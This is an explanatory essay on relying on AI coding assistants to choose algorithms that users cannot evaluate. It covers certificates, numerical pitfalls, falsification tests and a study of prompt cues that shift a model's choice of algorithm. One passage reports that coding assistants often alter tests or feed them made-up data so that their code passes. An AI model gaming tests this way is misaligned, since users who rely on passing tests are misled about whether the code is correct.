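# Relying on AI coding assistants to choose algorithms that users cannot evaluate

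## What is handed over when an assistant chooses the algorithm

A coding assistant writes computer programs in response to requests in ordinary language. Its core is a language model, a program that a company has trained on very large amounts of text, including published code, until it can plausibly continue almost any text. After the words "write a program that finds the shortest route between two towns", a plausible continuation is a program that does so. Someone who has never programmed can have working code within minutes. The assistant also chooses the algorithm, the step-by-step procedure the program follows, which is a decision that used to take training. Most tasks allow several algorithms, and they can differ enormously.

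Coding assistants vary in how much they leave to the user. A chat assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude, replies with code that the user puts in place by hand. Other assistants, such as GitHub Copilot, work inside the code editor and suggest the next few lines. A coding agent, such as Claude Code or Cursor, edits files and runs programs itself. *Ten Simple Rules for AI-Assisted Coding in Science* (Bridgeford, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) recommends agents for quick prototypes and large changes, with careful monitoring.

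*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an agent as a system that works in a loop, in which the language model plans a step, the surrounding software carries it out, and the result returns to the model as input for the next step. An agent can therefore try one algorithm, get an error and switch to another before the user sees anything. The user only makes the initial request and reviews the result at the end, and in the survey reported in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 51% of developers found it difficult to spot problems in plausible-looking code.

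### The algorithm selection problem

*The Algorithm Selection Problem* (Rice, 1975) breaks the general problem of choosing an algorithm into four parts: a set of problems, such as every route a delivery firm might need to plan; a set of algorithms that could handle them; a measure of performance, such as running time, memory or size of error; and a rule that assigns an algorithm to each problem. The ideal rule picks the algorithm that performs best on each problem. In practice nobody can work out in advance how every algorithm will perform on every problem, so in Rice's fuller version the rule relies on a few easily measured features of the problem, such as the number of roads on the map. The survey *Cross-disciplinary perspectives on meta-learning for algorithm selection* (2009) summarizes the problem as "Which algorithm is likely to perform best for my problem?"

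Engineers have built automatic selectors by listing candidate algorithms, timing each on sample problems and fitting a rule to the results. Anyone can then test that rule on new problems. A language model's choice also involves candidates, a measure of performance and a rule, but nobody has written them down. The candidates are whatever algorithms appeared in the training text, and the user seldom names a measure of performance. The rule is contained in the model's parameters, and details irrelevant to the task can affect its output. Narula, Rafique and Bindschaedler (2026) found in *The Invisible Lottery* that even team names and colour themes in a prompt could shift the choice.

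The choice of algorithm matters because, for a broad class of search methods, no single method is good enough to use everywhere. Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved this in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*. They considered the search for the best of a finite number of options, where the only way to learn how good an option is is to try it. Any two search methods do equally well when averaged over all possible problems of this kind.

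For example, a shopper might have time to visit only two of three shops, A, B and C. Each shop is either cheap or expensive, so there are eight possible combinations. One shopper always visits A and B. Another starts at A, then goes to B if A is cheap or C if A is expensive. Both find a cheap shop in six of the eight combinations, as does a shopper with any other plan that doesn't visit the same shop twice. A plan can beat the others only if the shopper already knows something about the shops, such as that C is always cheap.

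Wolpert and Macready's first theorem is the general version:

Σ*f* P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*₁) = Σ*f* P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*₂)

Here *f* is a problem (a town), *m* is the number of different options tried, *a*₁ and *a*₂ are two search methods, and *d* is the list of costs found. The chance of any given list, summed over every possible *f*, is the same for both methods.

Nobody faces every possible problem, and Wolpert and Macready agree that real problems have structure. Years of research on the travelling salesman problem, the search for the shortest tour through a set of cities, have produced methods that suit the tours researchers care about. But Wolpert and Macready argue that structure justifies a choice of algorithm only when someone knows what the structure is and chooses accordingly. They also warn that comparing methods on a few sample problems shows little about how those methods behave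 on other problems. Language models have probably learned a good deal about matching algorithms to problems from code that experts wrote, at least for common problems. But nobody can tell from the algorithm alone whether it suits the problem at hand.

Popular versions of the theorems tend to omit their limits. The theorems apply only to search by trial, and they count the options a method tries, not the time the computer takes. One algorithm can still be better than another at a fixed calculation.

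### Two programs for Fibonacci numbers

The Fibonacci sequence runs 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on, with each number the sum of the two before it. A programmer can turn that definition almost word for word into a recursive procedure, which calls itself to find the two previous numbers and then adds them. The procedure repeats work, though. To find the 20th number, it computes the 18th twice, the 17th three times, the 16th five times, and earlier ones even more often. A simple loop avoids this by starting from 0 and 1 and repeatedly adding the last two numbers, storing only those two.

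| *n* | Calls made by the recursion | Additions made by the loop |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 177 | 9 |
| 20 | 21,891 | 19 |
| 36 | 48,315,633 | 35 |
| 50 | 40,730,022,147 | 49 |

On a computer that handles ten million calls a second, the recursion takes about 0.002 seconds at *n* = 20, five seconds at *n* = 36 and more than an hour at *n* = 50. The loop is instant at all three. Both programs return 6,765 for *n* = 20, and a person who tries them only on inputs up to 20 will notice no difference.

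Narula and colleagues use the same example, with a stress test that required the program to finish *n* = 36 within one second. Another test ran programs on a lopsided data tree 2,000 levels deep. Of 2,775 plain recursive programs that language models wrote for the study's tasks, 735 failed tests of this kind.

A third program fails differently. It calculates the *n*th Fibonacci number with a formula that uses powers of the golden ratio, so it needs neither recursion nor a loop. It is fast and gives the right answer at *n* = 20 and *n* = 36. But computers store such powers to about 16 digits, and from around *n* = 71 the rounding error makes the last digit of the answer wrong. The program reports no error. This is called a silent failure, where code runs and gives a plausible but wrong answer.

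### Four questions about a suggestion

A person who receives an algorithm from an assistant would want to know four things about it.

1. Does it give right answers?
2. Does it scale, that is, will it still finish when the input is as large as it will be in real use?
3. Do the data meet its assumptions?
4. Does it solve the problem the person actually has?

Ordinary software tests can partly check whether a program gives right answers. A test runs the program on an input whose answer the tester already knows and compares the program's output with that answer. This gives good evidence about that input and weaker evidence about others, as the golden-ratio program shows. Tests can also check whether the program is fast enough on large inputs, but only if someone adds such an input and a time limit, and the person most likely to do that already suspects the algorithm is slow.

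An algorithm's assumptions are harder to test. In the example of the route between two towns, breadth-first search finds the route with the fewest stretches of road, which is the shortest route if all stretches are equally long. It passes a test on a regular grid of city blocks, but on a real map it can return a sensible-looking route that is miles too long. Dijkstra's algorithm allows for unequal lengths but requires that none of them be negative. That requirement can fail when "length" stands for the energy an electric van uses, because the van recovers charge going downhill. A test can expose either mismatch if the test data resemble the real data in the respect that matters, but a user who knew which respect that was would have little need for the test.

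The request itself may also describe the wrong problem. Suppose the firm asked for the shortest route but needs the van back by noon. The quickest route may be a different one. Tests written from the request can't reveal this mistake, because their expected answers contain it too. Bridgeford and colleagues distinguish framing a problem, which includes designing the algorithm, from coding, which means translating the result into a programming language. They warn that models can produce code that passes its tests while solving a problem in a scientifically inappropriate way, and that assistants often alter the tests, or feed them made-up data, so that the code passes. A user who also leaves the tests to the assistant may not even know whether the code is correct.

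*When Code Gets Cheap, Evaluation Gets Scarce* (Weber, Zimmermann and Franceschetti, 2026) describes how a single developer built an exam-grading system with coding assistants. The developer wrote none of the code by hand and had a first version in three working days, but deployment exposed assumptions that local tests had missed. Weber and colleagues conclude that reliable evaluation is now the scarce resource, by which they mean knowing that a result is correct and that it meets the actual need. This is only one project, but it is telling because the developer had engineering judgment that many users of these tools lack.

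In the van example, the firm knows its roads, vehicles and deadline. The assistant has methods from its training, but receives only the facts in the prompt or files. A justified choice needs both the facts and the methods, but a user who has never heard that negative lengths matter will not think to mention the hills.

### Reliance, and who is able to check

Users can still accept code they cannot evaluate. Researchers who study automated advice call this reliance and distinguish it from trust, which is an attitude rather than an action. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on the subject. In its definitions, overreliance means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting right advice. Reliance is appropriate when people can tell right advice from wrong and act on the difference. By that standard, someone who accepts everything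 from a very accurate system will do well but is not relying on it appropriately.

A person who cannot evaluate algorithms will fail that standard almost by definition. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) describes a more forgiving standard from automation research, called calibrated trust, under which people should rely on a system in proportion to its reliability. Overreliance then also includes accepting output more readily than the system's record warrants. A user who accepts an assistant's sorting routines without reading them, but asks a colleague to check its statistical models, could be well calibrated without being able to judge any program. But calibration depends on knowing how often the assistant is wrong on the user's own kind of problem, and few users know this.

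The usual experiments are a poor guide to how people fare when they cannot evaluate the algorithm an assistant chooses. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants gave their own answer, saw the AI's advice and could then revise. Two common measures are how often people switched from a wrong first answer to the AI's right one, and how often they kept a right first answer when the AI's advice was wrong. Neither measure applies to someone who has no idea which algorithm to use, because they have no first answer. The review does report that people who lack expertise in a task tend to rely on AI more, especially as the task becomes more complex.

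One source of overreliance is automation bias, which researchers first studied in aviation and healthcare. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring decisions, quotes a definition by Mosier and colleagues in which people use a machine's output as a shortcut in place of careful looking and thinking. This leads to two kinds of error. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine gave no warning, such as by putting the recursive Fibonacci program into service because nothing flagged it. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong recommendation, such as by replacing a sound method with a worse one on the assistant's advice.

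The idea of automation bias assumes that the user could have checked the output carefully, which is often true. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a programmer who accepts code with security holes despite having the expertise to act differently. According to *How Do Software Professionals Evaluate AI-Generated Code?* (2026), understanding code takes time and effort, which developers tend to avoid when finishing the task comes first. More time or a stricter reviewer might well help such a programmer.

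Other users could not check the assistant's work even if they tried, so advice to review it more carefully does not help them. One of the 20 developers interviewed for *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) had used AI to build a project with unfamiliar programming tools, and could verify how the project behaved but not its code. A scientist who asks for a solver, a ready-made program for some class of mathematical problems, may likewise be unable to evaluate its method, even if every line of the code is readable.

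No sharp line separates these users from the hurried programmer. The developer could probably have learned the tools with a textbook and a free month, so "cannot check" can mean that checking would take more effort than anyone would put in. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* cites evidence that people rely on an AI more when checking its output takes more effort. These users can also still check some things about a program. The developer could watch what the project did, and for some problems a program can supply a certificate, extra output that lets a simple check confirm the answer without any knowledge of how the program found it.

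## What a user can check without understanding the method

People can often check an answer they could not have found themselves. Someone stuck on a sudoku can still check a finished grid by confirming that every row, column and box contains each digit once and that the printed digits are unchanged. Many programs can include a similar check for their users.

### Answers that come with a proof

*Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) surveys programs designed to let users check an answer without understanding how it was produced. A certifying program returns a certificate, or "witness", along with its answer. A second program, the checker, takes the input, the answer and the certificate, and accepts only if the certificate proves that the answer is right for that input.

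Suppose a host wants to seat guests at two tables so that nobody shares a table with someone they have quarrelled with. An ordinary program answers only yes or no, which gives the host no way to check the answer. A certifying program also provides a seating plan if the answer is yes or, if the answer is no, a ring of an odd number of guests, each of whom has quarrelled with the next. Guests around the ring would have to alternate between the tables, but because their number is odd, the last would sit at the same table as the first, with whom they have also quarrelled. The host has to follow that argument, but doesn't need to know how the program found the ring or why such a ring exists whenever the seating is impossible.

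The method can therefore be "beyond the competence of the user", as McConnell and colleagues put it. They know of more than 100 certifying algorithms, including ones for the standard problems taught in an introductory course.

A user can check that a route is the shortest without knowing how the program found it. Say a direct road between two towns is 10 miles long, while the way through a village takes 3 miles and then 4. Breadth-first search returns the direct road because it counts stretches of road rather than miles. As a certificate, the program can label each place with its supposed distance from the start. The checker then confirms that no place's label exceeds a neighboring place's label plus the length of the road between them. Labels of 0 for the start, 3 for the village and 10 for the destination fail, because 3 + 4 is less than 10. If the destination's label is 7, they pass, and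 no route can be shorter than 7 miles, since the labels never rise by more than the miles driven. A delivery firm could catch the mistake this way without having heard of breadth-first search or its assumption that all stretches are equally long. The check also works with negative lengths, which Dijkstra's algorithm can't handle.

The user still has to trust the checker, but it is usually much shorter than the program it checks. In LEDA, a library of algorithms that Mehlhorn helped to build, one program for pairing up items is 280 lines long and its checker is 26. Two of the library's major programs were wrong when first released, despite extensive testing, which led its developers to adopt certificates. Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues note in *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* that current tools can prove a checker correct even when they cannot do so for the full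 algorithm.

Even a short checker can be wrong. McConnell and colleagues give the example of sorting, where a checker must do more than confirm that the output is in order. A program that returned an empty list would pass that test. The checker must also confirm that the output contains the same items as the input, using a copy of the input that the program could not alter. A user who asks the assistant for both the program and the checker needs someone to read the checker's few lines.

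A certificate also covers only one answer, so the user has to run the checker on each new answer. It doesn't guarantee that the program will finish on a larger input. For some hard problems, such as proving that a long list of logical conditions can't all hold at once, the certificate may be exponentially long.

### A correct proof for the wrong problem

In a linear program, the user wants the most or the least of some quantity, subject to limits, and both the quantity and the limits are sums of fixed multiples of the amounts chosen. Suppose a bakery makes *x* batches of cakes and *y* batches of bread, earning $300 on each batch of cakes and $200 on each batch of bread. In hundreds of dollars, it wants to maximize 3*x* + 2*y*. Neither amount can be negative, and there are three other limits:

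- The ovens can handle four batches: *x* + *y* ≤ 4.
- Cakes take one sack of flour a batch and bread takes three, and there are nine sacks: *x* + 3*y* ≤ 9.
- Customers will buy at most three batches of cakes: *x* ≤ 3.

A solver returns *x* = 3 and *y* = 1, for a profit of 11. The baker can easily confirm that this plan keeps within the limits and earns 11. To show that no plan earns more, the solver can supply a multiplier for each limit, here 2, 0 and 1. Adding twice the first limit to the third gives

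2(*x* + *y*) + *x* ≤ 2 × 4 + 3, which is 3*x* + 2*y* ≤ 11.

The left side is the profit, so no plan can beat 11. The same argument works for any linear program. If the task is to maximize *c*ᵀ*x* subject to *Ax* ≤ *b* and *x* ≥ 0, the certificate is a list *u* of non-negative multipliers with *u*ᵀ*A* ≥ *c*ᵀ. Then *c*ᵀ*x* ≤ *u*ᵀ*Ax* ≤ *u*ᵀ*b*, so a plan that reaches *u*ᵀ*b* must be the best. The strong duality theorem guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever there is a best plan. It is harder to prove, but the baker doesn't need it to check the certificate. Practical solvers round their numbers, so the two sides may only nearly match. To fix this, McConnell and colleagues suggest recomputing the solver's final answer in exact fractions.

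Now suppose the bakery also has a standing order for two batches of bread, and nobody told the assistant. The order adds the constraint *y* ≥ 2, so the best plan is two batches of each, for a profit of 10. The proof that the maximum profit is 11 still passes the user's check, because it is correct for the problem without the standing order.

The baker can catch this mistake by looking at the plan, which has only one batch of bread. If a plan obeys every rule the baker knows, forgetting to state one of them does no harm on that occasion. Adding a rule can only remove options, so a plan that was the best before and also obeys the new rule is still the best.

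An invented rule is harder to notice. If the assistant had limited cakes to two batches, the solver would have returned two batches of each, a plan that breaks none of the bakery's rules but earns 10 when 11 was possible. The certificate uses the limit *x* ≤ 2, so the baker could ask where that limit came from. It is reasonable to expect a baker to do this with three limits, but not with three thousand.

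### When a natural check misleads

A user can check the solution to a system of equations by putting it back into the equations. If both sides match exactly, the answer is right. But computers round most numbers, so the two sides usually differ slightly, and the user has to decide how large a difference to accept.

Take the equations *x* + *y* = 2 and *x* + 1.0001*y* = 2.0001. The solution is *x* = 1, *y* = 1. The wrong answer *x* = 2, *y* = 0 satisfies the first equation exactly and misses the second by only 0.0001. The mismatch is called the residual. Ipsen, in *Numerical Matrix Analysis*, is one of the textbook authors who derive bounds based on it. The usual bound for a system *Ax* = *b* with computed answer *x̂* is

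‖*x* − *x̂*‖ / ‖*x*‖ ≤ κ(*A*) × ‖*b* − *Ax̂*‖ / ‖*b*‖

The double bars denote the overall size of a list of numbers. The left side is the relative error, which the user cares about. The right side is the relative residual, which the user can compute, multiplied by the condition number κ(*A*) = ‖*A*‖ ‖*A*⁻¹‖. The bound holds because the error is *A*⁻¹ times the residual, so its size is at most ‖*A*⁻¹‖ times the residual's, and because ‖*b*‖ is at most ‖*A*‖ ‖*x*‖. In the example, the relative residual is about 0.000035 but the condition number is about 40,000, so the bound allows an error of 140%. The actual error is 100%.

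A large condition number is a property of the problem, but the choice of method can increase the error. *Seven Sins of Numerical Linear Algebra* (Higham, 2022) begins with inverting a matrix to solve a system, and compares this to solving 7*x* = 21 by computing 1/7 and multiplying by 21. On a four-digit calculator that gives 0.1429 × 21 = 3.001, while dividing 21 by 7 gives exactly 3.

Fitting a formula to data by least squares is a more serious example. There are more equations than unknowns, so the program finds the coefficients that minimize the overall mismatch. A textbook method, the normal equations, multiplies both sides of *Ax* = *b* by the transpose of *A* and solves *A*ᵀ*Ax* = *A*ᵀ*b*. It is short and fast, but it squares the condition number. *Issues with the normal equations*, a teaching notebook, gives an example in which this number rises from about 60,000 to 3.6 billion. The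 alternative, QR factorization, avoids the squaring by splitting *A* into a matrix *Q* with perpendicular columns of length one and a triangular matrix *R*, then solving *Rx* = *Q*ᵀ*b*.

Ordinary double-precision arithmetic keeps about 16 digits. As a rule of thumb, a problem with a condition number of 10⁸ loses about eight of them, so QR leaves about eight correct digits. The normal equations have a condition number of 10¹⁶, which can leave none. The notebook's example matrix has rows (1, 1), (ε, 0) and (0, ε), and for ε = 10⁻⁸ its condition number is about 1.4 × 10⁸. Every entry of *A*ᵀ*A* should be 1 or 1 + 10⁻¹⁶, but the computer rounds them all to 1. If the true coefficients are (1, 1), both normal equations become *x* + *y* = 2, which don't determine *x* and *y* separately. The wrong answer (2, 0) satisfies both equations and fits all three data points to within 0.00000001.

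A scientist who plots the fit will see nothing wrong. The fit may be fine for predicting similar data, but if *x* and *y* are meant to be the separate effects of two drugs, the answer is badly wrong.

According to *Conditioning and Stability*, a set of notes on a numerical textbook, the sensitivity of a least-squares problem is close to κ(*A*) when the residuals are small. When they are large, the problem itself can be more sensitive, and neither QR nor any other method changes that.

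A user can learn more by making up a problem with a known answer. *Instability in the normal equations* does this with 400 data points and the coefficients 1, 2 and 1. The standard solver in the programming language Julia, which avoids the normal equations, recovers the coefficients with a relative error of about 10⁻¹¹. The problem's condition number is about 18 million. The normal equations would square it, which would raise the theoretical limit on the error from four parts in a billion to about 7%. A user can run this test without knowing either method, but has to suspect that the data might be difficult, because both methods would solve an easy made-up problem accurately.

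### Questioning a model that nobody has checked

Optimization models, such as the bakery's linear program, suit another kind of check, in which the user changes the numbers and sees whether the results make sense. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (Li and Hai, 2026) starts from how an experienced analyst checks a junior colleague's model this way. For example, more oven space should never reduce the bakery's profit. If it does, the analyst knows the model is wrong, even without a correct model to compare it with.

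Li and Hai turn such questions into a set of automatic tests. Each number in the description gets a role, such as capacity, requirement, cost or reward. The tests then change the numbers, run the solver again and compare the results with what the roles imply. These tests need no correct model:

- Raising a capacity must not make the best result worse, and raising a requirement must not make it better.
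- If the aim is to minimize cost and every cost comes from meeting requirements, then setting all requirements to zero must bring the cost to zero.
- Making an activity extremely expensive must have the same effect as forbidding it.
- Swapping all the figures for two interchangeable products must leave the best result unchanged.

Li and Hai prove that a model which uses every number in its stated role passes all these tests in exact arithmetic. A failed test therefore proves a fault, provided the roles are right, but a model that passes may still be faulty. In their experiments, the tests raised no false alarms on 326 correct models. An earlier approach, which flags a model if an extreme change to a number barely changes the result, wrongly flagged 54.9% of them. A correct model's result can stay the same because some other limit is tighter.

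That is also why the tests miss the bakery's standing order. Suppose the baker did mention it, but the assistant left it out of the model. Raising the order from two batches to three then leaves the profit at 11. The test only requires that profit not go up, so the model passes. Li and Hai can't require the profit to change, because changing a correctly modeled rule often has no effect either. For example, a tenth sack of flour adds nothing to the bakery's profit.

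Li and Hai do have a test for omissions, which raises a requirement so far that no plan should be possible. But the test needs a correct description of the model's structure to establish that the task has become impossible, so it is not available in ordinary use. Li and Hai made 6,947 faulty models by inserting single errors into the correct ones. With the correct structure available, the tests caught 44.5% of the faulty models, including 42.9% of those with omitted rules. Without it, they caught 29.2% overall and none of those with omitted rules.

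A baker can test a scheduling program by giving it an order he knows is impossible. Four oven slots can't produce 100 batches of bread, so if the program still returns a plan when the standing order is 100, it is ignoring the order. He can test every other rule he remembers in the same way, without understanding how the program works.

Li and Hai also prove that their tests cannot detect some errors. One, doubling every profit figure, is harmless because it doubles the total without changing the best plan. Another is an extra rule that has no effect at the settings tested but might matter at others. The third is an error of units, such as reading nine sacks of flour as 90. More flour still never lowers the best profit, and the model passes every test that changes one number at a time. Only the swapping test can expose such an error, and only when the product is interchangeable with another.

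The main weakness of the tests in practice is that a language model assigns each number's role from the description, and it sometimes makes mistakes. Li and Hai examined 155 models that had been flagged even though their final answers were correct. About 23% had real defects that didn't change the answer, and the other 77% were flagged because the language model had misread a role. A later version of the tests skips numbers whose assigned role conflicts with how the model being tested uses them. It raised far fewer false alarms but also caught fewer faulty models.

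*VERISIMPL* (Abdul Rahman, Andrade Cuellar et al., 2026) uses the solver to set easier questions for a language model. For each limit in a candidate program, the solver produces one plan just inside the limit, one exactly on it and one just outside. The language model reads the original description and judges whether each plan is allowed. In a second kind of question, the solver gives the best plan with one value hidden, and the language model works out the missing value. Any disagreement between the language model and the solver counts against the program.

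With GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, the system solved an average of 65.5% of problems across four benchmarks. Programs that passed every check were correct 91.5% of the time, but only about a third of correct programs passed them all. With the reasoning model R1, the figures were 78.5% and 23%. Passing every check is therefore useful evidence that a program is correct, but much weaker evidence than a certificate.

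The remaining errors arise when the same misreading affects both the program and the check. In one problem, a pet food company wanted to maximize profit, but the program did not subtract the cost of grain and meat. In one run, the language model calculated the profit correctly from the description, so the program failed the check. In another run, the model left out the same costs, so the two wrong figures matched and the program passed. Abdul Rahman and colleagues also point out that their questions come from the candidate program, so none of them tests for a rule that the program left out.

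### What a formal proof covers

Unlike a certificate, which covers one answer, a formal proof can show that a program is right for every input its specification allows. The proof is written in a language strict enough for a computer to check each step, so a person who can't follow it can still rely on the result. McConnell and colleagues mention formal proofs of the four-colour theorem, a result about colouring maps, and of an implementation of Dijkstra's algorithm.

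The proof shows only that the program meets its specification, so someone still has to read the specification. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it, and a proof checker will accept the proof. The proof of Dijkstra's algorithm assumes that no length is negative, so it does not cover the electric van, whose "lengths" can be. The golden-ratio formula for Fibonacci numbers is proved for exact numbers, but a program that uses it with floating-point arithmetic makes rounding errors.

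A specification is usually easier to read than the program, but it is written in formal notation. A user who asks the assistant to translate it into English has the same problem as the pet food company, because one misreading could shape both the specification and the translation. Writing a precise specification can still be worthwhile. McConnell and colleagues report that designing checkers for LEDA revealed hidden assumptions in its specifications. One early program worked only if every point in a network was connected to something, a requirement nobody had written down.

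### Judging the adviser instead

When no direct check is available, the user can only decide how far to trust the assistant. Philosophers call this the novice/expert problem. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* describes two broad ways for a novice to decide between experts who disagree: assess the question itself, or assess the experts. The first is unpromising because the experts know more. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, takes the second and discusses five sources of evidence a novice could use. He assumes the novice lacks the time, money or ability to become an expert before deciding. His novice chooses between two people, but a user can create much the same situation by asking two assistants.

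**Arguments.** Goldman calls a statement esoteric if the novice can't judge whether it is true, and exoteric if the novice can. Most of an expert's argument is esoteric. A novice may still notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves some unanswered, and Goldman accepts this as a modest sign of expertise. He is more doubtful about quick, smooth replies, because skilled debaters can produce them without knowing more. Such replies are even weaker evidence when they come from an assistant, since a language model can write fluently about a bad method too. Li and Hai found that language models were as confident when they wrongly condemned correct optimization models as when they were right. The exoteric parts of an explanation are more useful. If the assistant mentions that its method requires lengths that are never negative, the delivery firm can check that against what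 it knows about its hills.

**Agreement.** Goldman uses probability to show when a second opinion adds something. Let *H* be the claim that a method suits the problem, and let *X* and *Y* be the events that two advisers endorse it. Their agreement multiplies the odds of *H* by

P(*X* | *H*) / P(*X* | not *H*) × P(*Y* | *X* and *H*) / P(*Y* | *X* and not *H*)

Suppose each adviser endorses 80% of suitable methods and 20% of unsuitable ones. One endorsement multiplies the odds that a method is suitable by four, which raises a user's confidence from 50% to 80%. If the second adviser's errors are independent of the first's, its endorsement raises this to 94%. But if the second agrees with the first 90% of the time, whether the first is right or wrong, its endorsement adds no evidence and the user should stay at 80%. Coady argues in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle about advisers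 who are not independent is not true in general, and that Goldman's formal argument rests on an illegitimate assumption. In practice, a user of assistants needs to know how often the second would object when the first is wrong.

Li and Hai had Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, formulate each problem eight times. On one benchmark, taking the most common answer gave 39.3% accuracy, against 35.1% for a single attempt. When a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-flash, reviewed the small model's work, it flagged 96.5% of the wrong formulations, but also 35.6% of those with the right answer. These results suggest that repeating a question to the same model adds little, while review by a different and better model can add a lot. The benefit of checking one leading assistant against another that learned from much the same code may fall somewhere in between.

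A user can check how other experts have appraised an adviser. For people, these appraisals include degrees and professional licences. The nearest equivalent for an assistant is its score on a benchmark, a standard set of problems that experts have prepared. Scores are easy to find, but they may not predict how well the assistant will do on the user's own work. Li and Hai cite a model that solved about 85% of textbook-style optimization problems and 38% of industrial ones. The benchmarks also contain errors. In 18 of the 207 problems that Li and Hai could compare, the published answer disagreed with the benchmark's official formulation.

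**Interests and biases.** Goldman cites a study of reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those with non-profit funding reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those that drug companies sponsored. An assistant's maker also has commercial interests, and a user could reasonably be wary if the assistant recommended the maker's own paid service. But checking for commercial interests doesn't help a user choose between two free sorting routines. Goldman worries more about a bias that a whole field shares, because a novice who consults more experts will only encounter the same bias. Assistants could share a bias if the code they learned from overuses a particular method.

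Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the best source of evidence about whether to trust them. A statement that only experts can assess today can be one that anyone can check later. Few people can predict an eclipse, but anyone in the right place on the day can see whether the prediction was right. Similarly, a user can see whether a program finishes on time or whether last month's sales forecast came true.

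Judging an assistant by its record works only for failures that eventually show. A bakery that earns 10 may never find out that it could have earned 11, and a scientist may publish the wrong drug effects and never learn of the error. A record of apparent successes could therefore include many unnoticed failures. Companies also replace their models often, so the record may be of a version the user no longer has. A user can build a better record by giving the current assistant problems of the same kind that have known answers or certificates, and counting how many it gets right.

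## Which algorithms language models choose

Narula and colleagues measured how the context in a prompt affects the choice of algorithm by running 46,535 requests through 15 model configurations, ranging from commercial models such as GPT-5 to open ones that anyone can download. The requests covered 11 small tasks. Eight were textbook exercises, such as finding a word in a text, and three were closer to everyday programming, such as limiting how many requests a website accepts in a given time.

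Each prompt combined a fixed task description with a cue, a piece of context that named no algorithm. Of the 19 types of cue, some stated a priority, such as saving memory. Others gave the model a persona, such as a junior developer, or mentioned a library the program already used. Two types were deliberately irrelevant: random identifiers, and labels such as team names, project codenames and colour themes.

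### Measuring a shift in the choice

Narula and colleagues sorted the programs into algorithm families, groups of programs that solve a task by the same basic approach. Their software turned each program into an abstract syntax tree, a diagram of how its parts fit together, and looked for patterns such as a function that calls itself, which suggests recursion. About 5% of the programs matched no family well enough to get a label.

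The steering effect of a cue is the change it makes to the probability that the model picks a particular family:

Δ = P(*a* | *c*, *s*) − P(*a* | *c*₀, *s*)

Here *a* is the family, *s* is the description of the task, *c* is the cue and *c*₀ is the baseline, normally a prompt with no cue. In the website task, 90.0% of programs used a method called a sliding window when the prompt had no cue. When the prompt said that memory was scarce, 3.6% did. The steering effect was therefore 3.6 − 90.0, or −86.4 percentage points. The cue also reduced the share of programs that passed the tests from 68% to 11%.

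Other cues produced large shifts too. These figures pool all 15 configurations:

| Task | Approach | Share under one cue | Share under another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listing the items in a tree | Recursion | 89% (readable code) | 0% (low memory) |
| Working out a sum typed as text | Running the text as code | 70% (prototype) | 6% (job interview) |
| Adding up each stretch of a list | Sliding window | 97% (speed) | 47% (correctness) |
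| Fibonacci numbers | Matrix exponentiation | 43% (academic) | 0% (junior developer) |

Running typed text as code can be dangerous because a malicious user could type a command instead of a sum. This shortcut passes ordinary tests, and models were most likely to use it when the prompt described the project as a prototype.

Narula and colleagues ran each prompt five times on GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Flash and GLM-4.7. For each model, task and type of cue, they took the largest difference between any two cues of that type. The median of these differences was 40 points. For the two irrelevant types of cue, the difference exceeded 15 points in 48% of cases.

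### The academic persona

One cue told the model that it was a computer science professor who preferred algorithms with proven bounds, meaning guaranteed limits on their running time or memory. Given this cue, the model used matrix exponentiation in 43% of its programs for the Fibonacci task. This method raises a two-by-two grid of numbers to the *n*th power, which puts the *n*th Fibonacci number in one corner. Repeated squaring makes the method fast, since it takes only ten squarings to reach the 1,024th number, while the simple loop needs 1,023 additions.

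When prompted with the persona, Claude Sonnet 4 used matrix exponentiation and passed the tests every time. Gemini 3 Flash used plain recursion, which passed because the tests used small numbers. GPT-5 tried matrix exponentiation in four of its five runs and failed the tests in all five. But GPT-5 could evidently write the algorithm correctly, because it did so and passed in all five runs when Narula and colleagues asked for matrix exponentiation by name.

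If the two prompts were equally likely to produce a correct program, a split this extreme would occur about once in 126 tries. That would be fairly strong evidence if the study had made only one comparison, but it made a great many, and a few would be this extreme by chance.

Overall, 80% of programs written under the academic persona passed, compared with 100% under the junior persona. Seven of the 35 academic-persona runs failed, and five of those used GPT-5, so the difference is mostly due to one model. Across the study, 17 programs that tried matrix exponentiation failed the tests. Fifteen of them went wrong at the very start of the sequence, where a user who printed the first few numbers would have noticed the error.

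### How much of the shift is noise

With only five runs per cue, the largest difference between any two cues tends to exaggerate a cue's effect. The team-name type has nine settings, including the prompt with no cue, so it has 45 runs per model and task. If a model uses its second most common algorithm in one run out of ten, regardless of the prompt, that algorithm will almost certainly appear at least once in the 45 runs. A single appearance is 20% of the runs for that cue, which is already more than 15 points. On average, the largest difference would be about 32 points, even though the cues had no effect.

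Narula and colleagues found that irrelevant cues caused an average shift of 26 points. The median shift was zero, so the cues changed nothing in at least half of the cases. The researchers set the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words, to zero, and many users expect that setting to give the same output every time. Yet in 16.5% of cases, five runs of an identical prompt produced more than one algorithm family. Some of the 48% figure, and perhaps much of it, could therefore be ordinary variation between runs.

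The evidence that irrelevant cues sometimes affect the choice of algorithm is stronger. In the Fibonacci task, 35% of programs used the efficient loop when the prompt had no identifier, compared with 68% to 84% when it contained a random one. The prompt without an identifier gave 46% in another part of the study, so chance can shift the figure by about ten points, but it probably doesn't explain a difference of at least 33 points.

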